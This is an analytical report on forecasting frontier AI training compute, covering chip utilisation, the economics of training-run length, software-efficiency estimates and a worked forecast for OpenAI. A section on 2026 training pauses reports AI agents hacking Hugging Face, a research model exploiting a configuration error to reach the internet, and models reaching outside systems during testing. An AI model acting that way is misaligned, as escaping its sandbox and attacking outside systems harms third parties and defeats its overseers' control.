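Epoch AI found that utilisation grew 1.1× a year, with a 90% interval of 1.0× to 1.2×, which includes no growth. Even 1.1× a year would account for only about 7% of the growth in training compute. Over two years it would add 21% to a run's compute, which is less than the usual error in estimating that compute.

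Utilisation also can't rise indefinitely, because the practical limit for an H100's matrix multiplications is about 80% of peak. A lab that now gets 36% could therefore gain at most a factor of 2.2. A lab whose capacity grows 4× a year gets the same increase from new chips in seven months.

The measurements since 2024 don't show a steady rise either. Large dense runs have stayed near 40–45% of the 16-bit peak, and the one recent sparse run that was fully documented was far below that. For a lab that already trains efficiently, constant utilisation in pre-training is a better assumption than 1.1× growth, with a separate and much lower figure for reinforcement learning. A lab with poor utilisation has more to gain. If the 11% figure for xAI applied to its training runs, reaching 33% would triple their compute without new chips, but xAI could make that gain only once.

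## How long a training run lasts

Labs have increased training compute partly by making their runs longer. Longer runs need no new hardware, but they delay the finished model while chips and methods improve elsewhere. Beyond a certain length, a lab is better off starting later with the improved chips and methods.

### The trend

Epoch AI finds that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4× a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 1.3× to 1.5×. The estimate is based on the 38 models that were among the five largest when they came out and have an estimated training time. At that rate, the length of a run about doubles over 24 months. Epoch AI's estimate for the period since 2018 is 1.53× a year, which would make runs 2.3 times as long over the same 24 months.

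A forecast also needs the current length of a training run. Epoch AI expects the trend to reach 8.6 months in May 2027. Projecting back from there at 1.4× a year gives 4.0 months for February 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-4.5. The middle of Epoch AI's range for that model's run is also about four months. The same trend gives 7.4 months for the end of November 2026.

There is little evidence that frontier runs have become that long. Reflection AI's Beam took less than two months in all, but it is much smaller than a frontier model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus says only that frontier training takes weeks or months. The uncertainty matters because a 7.4-month run gets almost twice as much compute from the same chips as the 120-day run in the earlier example.

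### The economic limit

Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022), in *The longest training run*, worked out when a longer run stops being worthwhile. Suppose a lab has a fixed budget, must finish on a certain date, and keeps the chips and methods it starts with. A longer run then has to start earlier, with worse chips and methods. If hardware and software together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L gives:

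effective compute ∝ L × e^(−g × L)

Starting a training run of length L slightly earlier increases training time at a proportional rate of 1/L, but makes every operation less valuable at rate g. The two effects balance when 1/L = g, so the best length is 1/g.

The continuous rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. Epoch AI uses 3× a year for software and 1.35× for hardware price-performance:

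g = ln 3 + ln 1.35 = 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40

L = 1 ÷ 1.40 = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

The 90% interval for the best length of a training run is 6.1 to 14.2 months. It is wide mostly because the rate of software progress is uncertain. If software progress is 6× a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best length is 5.7 months. Sevilla and colleagues originally got about 14.6 months because they used an older estimate of software progress, equivalent to 1.7× a year.

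Epoch AI estimates that the trend in run length will meet this limit in May 2027. It drew many pairs of values for the trend and the limit, then calculated when each pair would meet, which gave an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. Frontier labs may therefore already have reached the limit.

Missing the best length by a few months costs little:

| Run length | Effective compute, software at 3× a year | Effective compute, software at 6× a year |
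|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 67% of the maximum | 84% |
| 4 months | 79% | 94% |
| 6 months | 94% | nearly 100% |
| 8.6 months | 100% | 91% |
| 12 months | 94% | 70% |

If software efficiency grows 3× a year, lengthening a run from 4 months to 8.6 raises physical compute by a factor of 1.9 but effective compute by only 26%, because the longer run starts 4.6 months earlier, with methods that are 1.5 times less efficient. A forecaster should therefore multiply a run's FLOP by software efficiency at the start of the run. Using efficiency at the end would count methods that did not exist when the run began.

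### Changing chips and methods during a run

Epoch AI leaves growing budgets out of its 8.6-month limit because labs can add new chips to a run as they arrive. If software stood still, that would be right, since a lab that can add chips gains nothing by waiting for a bigger budget. But if the run keeps its original methods, every chip that joins later has to use them too. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added this case to their article. With s, h and b as the continuous growth rates of software, hardware price-performance and budget, the best length solves:

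(1 + s ÷ (b + h)) × h × L + (s × b ÷ (b + h)²) × (e^((b + h) × L) − 1) = 1

With the growth rates from 2022, the limit on run length is 10.2 months, well below the 14.6 months for a fixed budget. With Epoch AI's newer rates and compute spending that grows 3× a year, as OpenAI's has, the limit falls to 6.6 months. The trend in run length would have reached that limit around July 2026, ten months before Epoch AI's date.

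Labs can also update some of their software during a run. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *The longest training run* points out that labs regularly save their runs and can resume them with an improved learning method. ByteDance's engineers, for example, sped up their code while a model was training. If a lab could apply every software improvement during a run, only hardware progress would limit the run, and the best length would be more than three years. In practice, a lab can replace code or add better data fairly easily, but changing the model's basic design usually means starting again.

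| Assumptions | Best run length |
|---|---|
| All software updated during the run | 40 months |
| Software 2× a year | 12.1 months |
| Software 3× a year | 8.6 months |
| Software 3×, spending 3×, chips added during the run | 6.6 months |
| Software 6× a year | 5.7 months |
| Software 3×, spending 3×, no chips added | 4.8 months |

All the rows use 1.35× a year for hardware. With the 1.49× a year that Epoch AI has measured since 2023, the 8.6 months would fall only to 8.0.

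Renting chips could make training runs much shorter for a lab that needs only a small part of the rental market. Sevilla and colleagues note that such a lab should wait until just before its deadline, then train briefly on a very large number of chips. Frontier labs can't do this with their largest runs. GPT-4.5 probably occupied 20% to 50% of OpenAI's chips, so training it in half the time would have required 40% to 100% of them.

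### Whether labs behave this way

*Empirical evidence against the longest training run*, from a 2023 mentorship programme between Epoch AI and Harvard students, tested the theory on 95 past runs. On average, the chips used were two and a half years behind the newest available, which roughly doubled the cost of each FLOP. Developers could also have bought more compute per dollar by training for longer. The post reports more than 95% confidence that the theory does not describe how developers chose the length of their runs.

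That conclusion is convincing for AI research in general but less so for frontier labs. Even the post's separate check on large runs included any run above 10²⁰ FLOP, a three-thousandth of GPT-3's compute. The longest run in the data lasted six months, which the post counts as disproving a version of the theory with a limit of 5.4 months. But by the theory's formula, extending a run from 5.4 months to six would reduce effective compute by less than 1%.

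Another objection in the post is that chips improve in jumps, every one to two years, so a lab that waits a few months often gets the same chips. The effect of this is limited because software accounts for almost 80% of the combined rate of improvement in Epoch AI's calculation. But software doesn't improve smoothly either, and members of EleutherAI, an open research group, told the post's author that developers find progress too hard to predict to plan their runs around it.

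In a reply published with the post, an Epoch AI researcher agreed that developers mostly weigh the gains from further training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. The researcher still expected training runs to last no more than about a year.

### Release intervals and competition

How much a lab loses by releasing late depends on how fast its rivals improve. Suppose a lab is about to finish a four-month run and considers extending it to 8.6 months on the same chips. The longer run would use 2.15 times the compute. But if rivals' capacity grows 4× a year and their software improves 3× a year, the effective compute of their new runs grows 2.6× in the extra 4.6 months, so the lab would fall behind. At these growth rates, a run stops gaining on rivals' new runs after 4.8 months. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has said that US AI companies are rarely more than a few months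 apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

Labs now release models more often than they could if they trained them one after another. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post about Anthropic, dates Claude Opus 5.5 to 22 September 2026 and two more Anthropic models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, to 9 November, 48 days later. A four-month run doesn't fit in that gap, so Anthropic must have trained the models at the same time or built some of them by further post-training of an existing base model (one that has finished pre-training).

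Frequent releases mainly limit how long a lab can spend on post-training between releases. They don't show that pre-training has become shorter, because several releases can share a base model. Epoch AI's method counts the base model's compute in the total for each model built on it, so a forecaster who treats each release as a new run will greatly overestimate how much training the lab does. The time between new base models is the useful interval for forecasting large pre-training runs, but labs seldom disclose it.

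Release dates can also lag well behind the end of training. GPT-4.5 probably finished its main run in September 2024 and came out five months later. According to a post by Amodei, reported by Tech Trenches, Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. A forecast for models released by a given date has to allow for this lag.

Because labs compete, a run of four to five months is more plausible than the 7.4 months from the trend line, and labs have little reason to keep lengthening their runs by 1.4× a year. If run length stayed constant and the other factors kept growing as before, training compute would grow about 3.6× a year instead of 5×, or 13-fold instead of 25-fold over 24 months.

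### OpenAI's pauses in 2026

In 2026, labs also delayed training on purpose. OpenAI's first pauses followed a July incident in which its AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI immediately stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then allowed these jobs to resume case by case. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.

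OpenAI announced the two-week pause on 18 August, when its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, reports that the run restarted on 28 August. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that other research and work on customer products continued, and OpenAI also said in September that the pause had not halted all research.

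The next pause came in September, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI as saying that it resumed reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after stopping, so the pause began on 20 September. Training resumed without internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

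### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic suspended some cybersecurity tests and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments after models reached outside computer systems during testing, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) puts the training pause at several weeks.

Anthropic's larger delay affects pre-training. In an essay of 30 November, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. His main reasons were the security of the model's parameters and the quality of its alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches human intentions. Anthropic postponed the start of a run and did not interrupt one, so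 headlines about a halt are misleading. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if safety progress was unsatisfactory in January.

Anthropic's prospectus of 26 October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. Tech Trenches treats the two statements as describing the same delay, which seems right, so a forecaster should not add them together. It adds that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or can check the new one. It still accepts that there was some delay, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

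| Lab | What stopped | Length | Status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on models intended for release | Two weeks | Ended by 18 August |
| OpenAI | Largest planned reinforcement learning run | Start date not public | Ended 28 August |
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of frontier models | 11 days | Ended 1 October |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning environments | Several weeks | End date not public |
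| Anthropic | Start of pre-training for the next model | At least six weeks | Continuing until at least January |

Anthropic has also begun waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to develop more capable ones, as UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports. Amodei recommends waiting 60 to 90 days. Waiting slows the research that precedes a run but doesn't change the length of the run.

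### What a pause costs

If a 120-day run loses two weeks and still has to finish on time, it performs 12% fewer FLOP, which would reduce the earlier example from 1.8 × 10²⁷ to 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. If the lab instead finishes two weeks late, the run loses no compute, but frontier training compute grows 6% in the meantime, assuming 5× growth a year.

A pause that affects only reinforcement learning, as OpenAI's did, removes even fewer FLOP. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 60 of the 120 days at 5% utilisation and pre-training takes the other 60 at 35%. Reinforcement learning then accounts for an eighth of the FLOP, and losing 14 days of it reduces the run's total by about 3%. The effect on the finished model might be larger, because it would miss almost a quarter of its reinforcement learning.

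OpenAI's new monitoring could add as much time to a training run as the pause. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute it covers, though the figure varies widely between jobs. If four fifths of the chips in reinforcement learning generate attempts, as with Beam, monitoring every attempt would add 16% to the stage's compute. On the same number of chips, a 90-day stage would take 14 days longer, and every later run would have the same overhead.

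Postponing a run can make it larger. If Anthropic's capacity grows 4× a year, the same share of its chips provides 17% more computing power six weeks later. But a 120-day run postponed by six weeks to early January will finish in early May instead of late March, so a forecast for the end of April based on the original schedule would include a run that Anthropic had not yet finished.

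## From physical to effective compute

The last factor in the accounting identity is software efficiency, which converts physical compute into effective compute. It includes gains from both better algorithms and better training data.

Suppose a lab trained a model with 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in November 2025. A year later, its new methods can match that model's average score on a fixed set of benchmarks with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so software efficiency is 3. The lab then trains a larger model with 1.8 × 10²⁷ FLOP, three times as many as in 2025. Relative to the first run, its effective compute is:

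3 (physical) × 3 (software) = 9 times as large

The new run's effective compute is 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, with November 2025 as the base date and the benchmark set as the task. If the new methods saved nothing on another task, such as translation, the new run would have three times the first run's effective compute for that task. The example also assumes that the saving is as large for the new run as for the smaller one. To check this, the lab would have to use 5.4 × 10²⁷ FLOP on a run with its old methods.

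### Two ways to measure software efficiency

The simpler method is to choose a score and track the least compute that anyone has used to reach it. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) did this for AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012. By 2019, matching AlexNet's score took 44 times less compute, a gain of about 1.7× a year.

Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that the measured contribution of algorithms depends heavily on the score models must reach. Early models could have reached an easy score with a little more compute, so better algorithms look unimportant. They might have needed an almost unlimited amount to reach a hard score, so algorithms appear to account for nearly all the improvement. Hernandez and Brown suspected that efficiency often improves fastest before any model has reached a capability, when the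 improvement can't yet be measured.

The other method fits an equation to many models at once. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), the source of the widely used figure of 3× a year, applied it to models from 2012 to 2023. It measured their loss, which is their error in predicting the next token. In its equation, loss falls as the number of parameters N and the amount of data D increase, and both count for more each year:

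effective parameters = N × e^(a × years)

effective data = D × e^(b × years)

The fitted values of a and b imply that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 each year. Using updated data, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 for that factor. The equation also assumes that all labs have equally good software at any one time, which is clearly false. The economist Parker Whitfill has argued that this could bias the estimate in either direction and that true growth might be as much as nine times slower.

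Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used benchmark scores instead of loss. They combined 1,324 scores, from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, into a single capability scale, then related capability to training compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the software. To find k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama family, since each generation used the same methods and data throughout. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models, so the yearly gain in efficiency was:

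e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168) ≈ 6

This estimate depends on only 12 Llama models. The first two generations give 5× and 4× a year, but Llama 3.1 gives 20×. The full range is 1× to 50× a year. Ho and colleagues distrust the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it.

### Catch-up and frontier progress

The highest published figures are for catch-up progress, which is how fast developers reduce the compute needed to reproduce an existing capability. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit focused on AI risk, estimates this rate at 16× to 60× a year between 2023 and 2025.

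The full version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, posted on LessWrong, fits trend lines to the lowest training compute used so far to reach each of 12 levels on an index of ten benchmarks. The median line shows the compute needed falling 16× a year, and a weighted average gives about 60×, but individual lines range from 2× to 30,000×. One problem is that the first model to reach a level may have used far more compute than it needed. For example, Grok 3 was first at one level, so the much smaller Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released a week later, looks like a tenfold gain in efficiency. Leaving out Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model lowers the weighted average to 44× and leaves the median at 16×.

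Catching up is easier than advancing the frontier because developers know that the goal is achievable and may know how the leader reached it. They can also use the leading model to generate training data, or train a smaller model to imitate it (distillation). None of this helps a lab trying to go beyond every existing model. However, if extra compute adds little at the frontier, a better algorithm there could be worth an enormous amount of compute.

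MIRI includes distilled models because future developers will also have existing models to distill from. That is reasonable for forecasting when a smaller company will match today's best model. The 3× and 6× estimates are a better starting point for forecasting a frontier lab's next run, because that requires the frontier rate.

### The estimates compared

Several other estimates cover newer data or different measures. For example, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, found that the compute needed to reach a given time horizon fell about 3.5× a year. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. The paper used time horizons published by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

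*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates into a rate of 2.5× a year. The main estimate measures inference, so the result is only indirect evidence about training. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) reports a gain of 1.57× a year, based on small models trained with the methods and data of different years. Epoch AI tried to include post-training, and its best guess in 2026 was 10× a year.

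| Source | What the estimate measures | Gain per year | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Training compute for a fixed loss, 2012–2023 | 3× | 1.5–64× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues | Training compute for a fixed capability score | 6× | 1–50× |
| MIRI | Least compute to match an existing score, 2023–2025 | 16–60× | 2–200× (80%, around a best guess of 20×) |
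| Whitfill and colleagues | Training compute for a fixed time horizon | 3.5× | 1.9–37× (95%) |
| Epoch AI | Judgement covering all training compute | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |
| Tadepalli | Mainly inference compute for a fixed score | 2.5× | 1.5–7.5× |
| Patel and Han | Pre-training of small models, 2019–2025 | 1.6× | 1.5–1.65× (one standard deviation) |

The narrow range in the last row covers only the measurement error in one set of small experiments. The other ranges are wide mainly because few models have both a reliable compute figure and comparable scores. Over 24 months, growth of 3× a year compounds to 9×, and growth of 10× a year compounds to 100×, so the choice of estimate can change a forecast of effective compute more than tenfold.

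Many publications repeat these estimates without adding new measurements. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 2× to 6× a year from a 2024 study, and *The Closing Window* (2026) gives 3× to 60× from three sources. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) puts the growth of effective compute at a conservative 10× a year. It puts the growth of physical compute at about 4× a year, which implies 2.5× for software, although it also cites the 6× estimate.

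Agreement between sources can also be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three figures of about 3× to 4× a year. One is for pre-training, another comes from the price of running models, and the third is a guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

### Gains that depend on scale

A single yearly multiplier assumes that better software saves the same proportion of compute in small runs as in large ones. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training small models with and without particular innovations. Together, the innovations they tested made training 7.9 times more efficient, well below the 21.7 times they got by multiplying the separate gains. Including published estimates for other improvements, the total was still under 100-fold, whereas *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated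 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023.

Gundlach and colleagues explain most of the difference by scale. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, replaced an older one called the LSTM. In their experiments, it needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach one level of loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. They extrapolate this advantage to 352-fold for a typical notable model of 2023. A better balance between parameters and data in large runs adds another 3.7-fold, and smaller improvements bring the total to about 3,360-fold, or 2.1× a year. (On the same 11-year basis, 22,000-fold is 2.5× a year, a little below the usual figure.)

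Some measured software progress may come from the growth of compute. If compute grows 4.1× a year, the advantage of a modern mixture-of-experts transformer over the LSTM grows 63% a year without any new invention, while its advantage over an ordinary transformer stays at twofold. If compute grew 2× a year, the advantage over the LSTM would grow only 27% a year.

The evidence for this is suggestive but far from conclusive. The LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so applying them to 2023 models means extrapolating by about five orders of magnitude. *Algorithmic progress in language models* found that the benefit of extra parameters and data had changed negligibly over time. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found no statistically significant change in the benefit of extra compute since 2022, but its estimates all pointed towards a larger benefit, so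 they don't rule out the effect.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates an extreme version of scale dependence:

capability = min(A, T) × T

T is training compute and A is algorithm quality. Once A is larger than T, better algorithms add nothing until training compute catches up. But the paper suggests another explanation for the findings of Gundlach and colleagues. Labs may have developed algorithms suited to large runs because they expected to keep scaling up. If compute stopped growing, they might look for different improvements.

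For a near-term forecast, the effect of scale on software progress matters mostly if compute growth changes. While compute grows at its past rate, the past rate of software progress already includes any benefit from scale. If compute growth slows, a forecast that keeps the software multiplier fixed may be too high.

### Better data and distillation

Better data may have contributed more than better algorithms, as Millidge (2025) argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*. Patel and Han's experiments support this for small models. They combined model designs and public datasets from different years in runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Between 2019 and 2025, newer data made training 12 times more efficient, and newer designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. Multiplying the two would give a 44-fold gain, but the measured gain of 1.57× a year compounds to only about 15-fold over six years.

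These results may not apply to frontier models. Patel and Han tested their models on fairly easy questions, and they note that small models benefit more from careful data selection because they can store less. Large models may do better with more data of lower average quality. Several of the newer designs also made larger runs possible, which doesn't show up as a saving in a small run.

A gain counts toward effective compute whether it comes from data or algorithms, but its source affects whether such gains will continue. Most of the datasets that Patel and Han tested are selections from the same collection of web pages, and labs can improve a fixed collection only so far. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, which might extend the supply.

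Distillation also creates an accounting problem. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of the performance of BERT, the model it imitated, and used 3% as much training compute. That is a 33-fold saving if only DistilBERT's own training run is counted, but the two models' runs together used 103% of BERT's compute and ended with a slightly weaker model. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models for this reason, but developers often don't disclose distillation, so the dataset probably still contains some.

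### Different multipliers for different tasks

Reasoning training helps much more on problems with checkable answers than on many other tasks. Epoch AI estimated a tenfold saving in pre-training compute for early reasoning models, based on difficult science and mathematics questions. On a task that reasoning doesn't help, the multiplier would be 1 instead of 10, so a run of 10²⁷ physical FLOP could count as 10²⁸ effective FLOP for mathematics but only 10²⁷ for that task.

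Ho and colleagues' single capability score predicts most results fairly well, explaining 71% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 25 results. The exceptions follow a pattern. Claude models do better than predicted at coding and worse on a test that uses images, and Gemini models tend to do the opposite. An average multiplier is therefore reasonable for a broad set of tasks but could be badly wrong for a particular skill.

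Some of the measured progress also comes from shifting computation from training to inference. MIRI compared models at their highest reasoning settings, so a newer model could match an older one with less training but much more computation per answer. Its training would look more efficient, but the lab would need more chips to serve customers. Labs also increasingly train for the benchmarks, which raises scores more than it improves the models' general usefulness.

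### Why software progress depends on compute

Labs need chips to run the experiments that lead to better methods, and some of those experiments have to be large. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on GPT-4.5's pre-training, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale".

Whitfill and colleagues model this dependence with an equation from the economics of research:

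growth in A per year ∝ A^(1 − β) × E^λ

A is software efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments. The exponent λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β measures how much harder new improvements become to find. If experimental compute grows steadily, software progress settles at:

log growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × log growth of E

They assume that only experimental compute limits research, and that it grows at the same rate as training compute. They also assume that the 2019–2025 relationship between compute and time horizons will continue. Under these assumptions, halving the logarithmic growth of compute also halves that of software.

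If a lab's training and experimental compute both grow 4× a year and its software improves 3× a year, its effective compute grows 12× a year. If compute growth slows to 2×, software growth falls to the square root of 3, or about 1.7×, and effective compute grows 3.5× a year. A forecaster who kept software growth at 3× would expect effective compute to grow 6× a year, or 36-fold over 24 months instead of 12-fold. The real error would be somewhat smaller, because software growth would take some months to adjust.

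Whitfill and colleagues also try a version of the model that includes research staff as well as compute. It gives labour about two thirds of the weight in research and sets λ ÷ β at about 0.95. With experimental compute growing 4× a year and staff 1.6×, software would improve 2.1× a year. If compute growth fell to 2×, software would still improve 1.7× a year. Tadepalli uses faster staff growth, about 2.4× a year, which would raise these rates to 2.7× and 2.1×. If researchers matter this much, a compute slowdown would reduce software progress considerably less than the main model predicts.

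Whitfill and colleagues study a slowdown that comes late in the decade. They use OpenAI's spending projections, under which compute stays close to its past trend until about 2028. Their model therefore gives little reason to lower the rate of software progress for the next 24 months, unless shortages of money, chips or buildings slow a lab sooner. A lab could also raise physical compute now by moving chips from experiments to its largest run, but this would slow its later software progress.

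### AI-assisted research

AI models that do research work could offset a shortage of staff, and AI companies already report that they speed up research. Tadepalli's model gives a rough idea of the possible effect. It measures the returns to research as the growth of software efficiency divided by the growth of research labour, both in logarithms:

0.92 ÷ 0.86 = 1.07

With these returns, each doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times more efficient. If AI assistance raised the growth of research labour from 2.4× to 3.5× a year, software would eventually improve about 3.8× a year instead of 2.5×. The returns are very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52.

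Tadepalli also calculates whether AI could speed up its own development indefinitely with a fixed amount of compute. This happens in 49% of his simulations, though he warns against reading that as a probability. His model omits limits on training and experimental compute, which might leave much faster researchers waiting longer for the same chips. It therefore can't show whether AI assistance would overcome the constraint that Whitfill and colleagues describe.

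How much AI assistance speeds up software progress depends a lot on how well small experiments predict the results of large ones. Patel and Han relay AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's point that automated researchers could find many data improvements simply by testing different datasets. If small tests are enough, AI assistance could speed up software progress within the forecast period, but compute will still limit the largest gains if they appear only in large runs. Epoch AI's analysis estimates only about a 15% chance of software improving 100,000-fold in a year, even if labs fully automated AI research.

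## Combining the factors into a forecast

A forecaster has to multiply the separate estimates of capacity, allocation, utilisation, run length and software efficiency without using any piece of evidence twice. The following steps help to keep them apart:

1. Choose one quantity, one lab and one date, and name the source that will settle the question.
2. Estimate the lab's capacity at the start of the period.
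3. Estimate how much capacity the lab can afford at the end of the period and how much its suppliers can deliver, and take the smaller amount.
4. Estimate the changes in allocation, utilisation and run length, and for effective compute also the change in software efficiency.
5. Give each factor a range and combine the ranges.
6. Compare the result with the trend in past training runs and explain any gap.

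### A forecast for OpenAI

Suppose we want to forecast how much larger OpenAI's biggest completed final training run will be at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026. Errors that affect both estimates equally cancel out of the ratio. If OpenAI's gigawatt figures turned out to include cooling, for example, both estimates would fall but the growth between them would stay the same. Epoch AI allows for such shared errors in its model of Anthropic by giving the reported cloud bills for 2024 and 2025 a correlation of 0.5.

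OpenAI doesn't publish the training compute of its models, so outsiders may never learn whether a forecast of it was right. A forecaster who wants a score should also forecast OpenAI's capacity in gigawatts, which the company has disclosed for the end of each year from 2023 to 2025.

The best baseline for OpenAI's capacity at the end of 2026 is still the 5 to 6 GW from outside forecasts that Epoch AI cited in May. For 2027, OpenAI told investors that it expected capacity in the "low-double-digit range" of gigawatts. Quartz (2026) reports that OpenAI expected this "within a year", or by April 2027, whereas Epoch AI gives the date only as 2027 and uses 12 GW at the end of that year as an illustration. The later date is more plausible, because OpenAI would otherwise have to more than double its capacity in about four months.

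Growth from 5.5 GW to 12 GW is 2.2×. OpenAI's computing power per watt grew about 1.3× a year through 2025, and at the largest data centres it has grown about 1.4× a year. With the midpoint of those rates, capacity in H100e grows:

(12 ÷ 5.5) × 1.35 ≈ 2.9×

Going from 6 GW to 10 GW with a 1.3× gain per watt gives 2.2× growth, and going from 5 GW to 14 GW with a 1.4× gain gives 3.9×. A 90% range of 2.2× to 4× is therefore reasonable.

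A calculation based on the chips gives a slightly lower result. If OpenAI added only GB200s in 2026, it would end the year with about 6.1 million H100e. Adding another 6.5 GW of GB200s would bring the total to 13.9 million, or 2.3 times as many. If the added chips instead needed 30% less power per H100e, the total would reach 17.3 million, or 2.8 times as many. Both multiples are within the range but below its midpoint of 3.0.

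The next step is to check whether OpenAI could pay for 12 GW. In 2025, it paid about $13 billion per gigawatt-year. At that price, growing steadily from 1.9 GW to 5.5 GW in 2026 would cost $48 billion, close to the $50 billion that Epoch AI reports OpenAI has committed to spend. The table shows what different 2027 budgets would buy at the same price:

| Growth in spending in 2027 | Compute budget | Average capacity | Capacity at the end of 2027 |
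|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | $100 billion | 7.7 GW | 9.9 GW |
| 2.3× | $114 billion | 8.8 GW | 12 GW |
| 3× | $150 billion | 11.5 GW | 17.6 GW |

If OpenAI's spending triples in 2027, as the company plans for 2026, it could afford far more than 12 GW, and delivery would be the limit. If spending only doubles, money would limit it to just under 10 GW. OpenAI plans to spend around $600 billion on chips and data centres through the end of the decade, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Quartz. If that total starts with 2026, the growth forecast for 2027 would fit within the plan, since spending $50 billion in 2026 and $114 billion in 2027 would leave about $145 billion a year for 2028 to 2030.

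Delivery is harder to judge. The additional 6.5 GW would be 13% of the capacity that SemiAnalysis expects the world to add in 2027, or 26% of Gerstner's lower forecast. Some of OpenAI's contracts for 2027 will also be only partly complete by the end of that year. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) reports that the cloud company TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457 MW of AMD chips. According to ServerNews' *OpenAI арендует у TensorWave 457 МВт ИИ-мощностей на базе AMD Instinct*, the first chips should be available in the first half of 2027 and the rest by early 2028.

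For the other factors, a forecaster can start from no change and allow for movement in either direction. OpenAI's training allocation could fall to 0.7 times its current level if customers use more of the new chips, or rise to 1.4 times if OpenAI concentrates its chips on one large run. A range of 0.85 to 1.15 for utilisation allows for better engineering and for slightly more reinforcement learning. A range of 0.75 to 1.3 for run length corresponds to 90 to 156 days if runs now last 120 days. A range of 2 to 6 for software efficiency covers the main estimates of progress at the frontier.

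### Combining the ranges

If each factor follows a lognormal distribution, its logarithm follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The factor's median is then the square root of the low end of its range times the high end. The standard deviation of its logarithm is:

σ = ln(high ÷ low) ÷ 3.29

The 3.29 is the width of the middle 90% of a normal distribution, measured in standard deviations.

| Factor | 90% range | Median | σ | Share of variance in effective compute |
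|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | 2.2–4 | 2.97 | 0.18 | 15% |
| Allocation | 0.7–1.4 | 0.99 | 0.21 | 20% |
| Utilisation | 0.85–1.15 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 4% |
| Run length | 0.75–1.3 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 12% |
| Software | 2–6 | 3.46 | 0.33 | 49% |

Multiplying the first four medians gives growth of 2.9× in physical compute. If the factors are independent, their variances (the squares of σ) add:

√(0.18² + 0.21² + 0.09² + 0.17²) ≈ 0.34

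The ends of the 90% range are 1.645 standard deviations from the median, so the range extends by a factor of e^(1.645 × 0.34), or about 1.74, in each direction. Physical compute therefore grows 2.9×, with a range of 1.6× to 5.0×.

Adding software raises the median to 9.9× and σ to 0.47, so effective compute grows about 10×, with a range of 4.5× to 22×.

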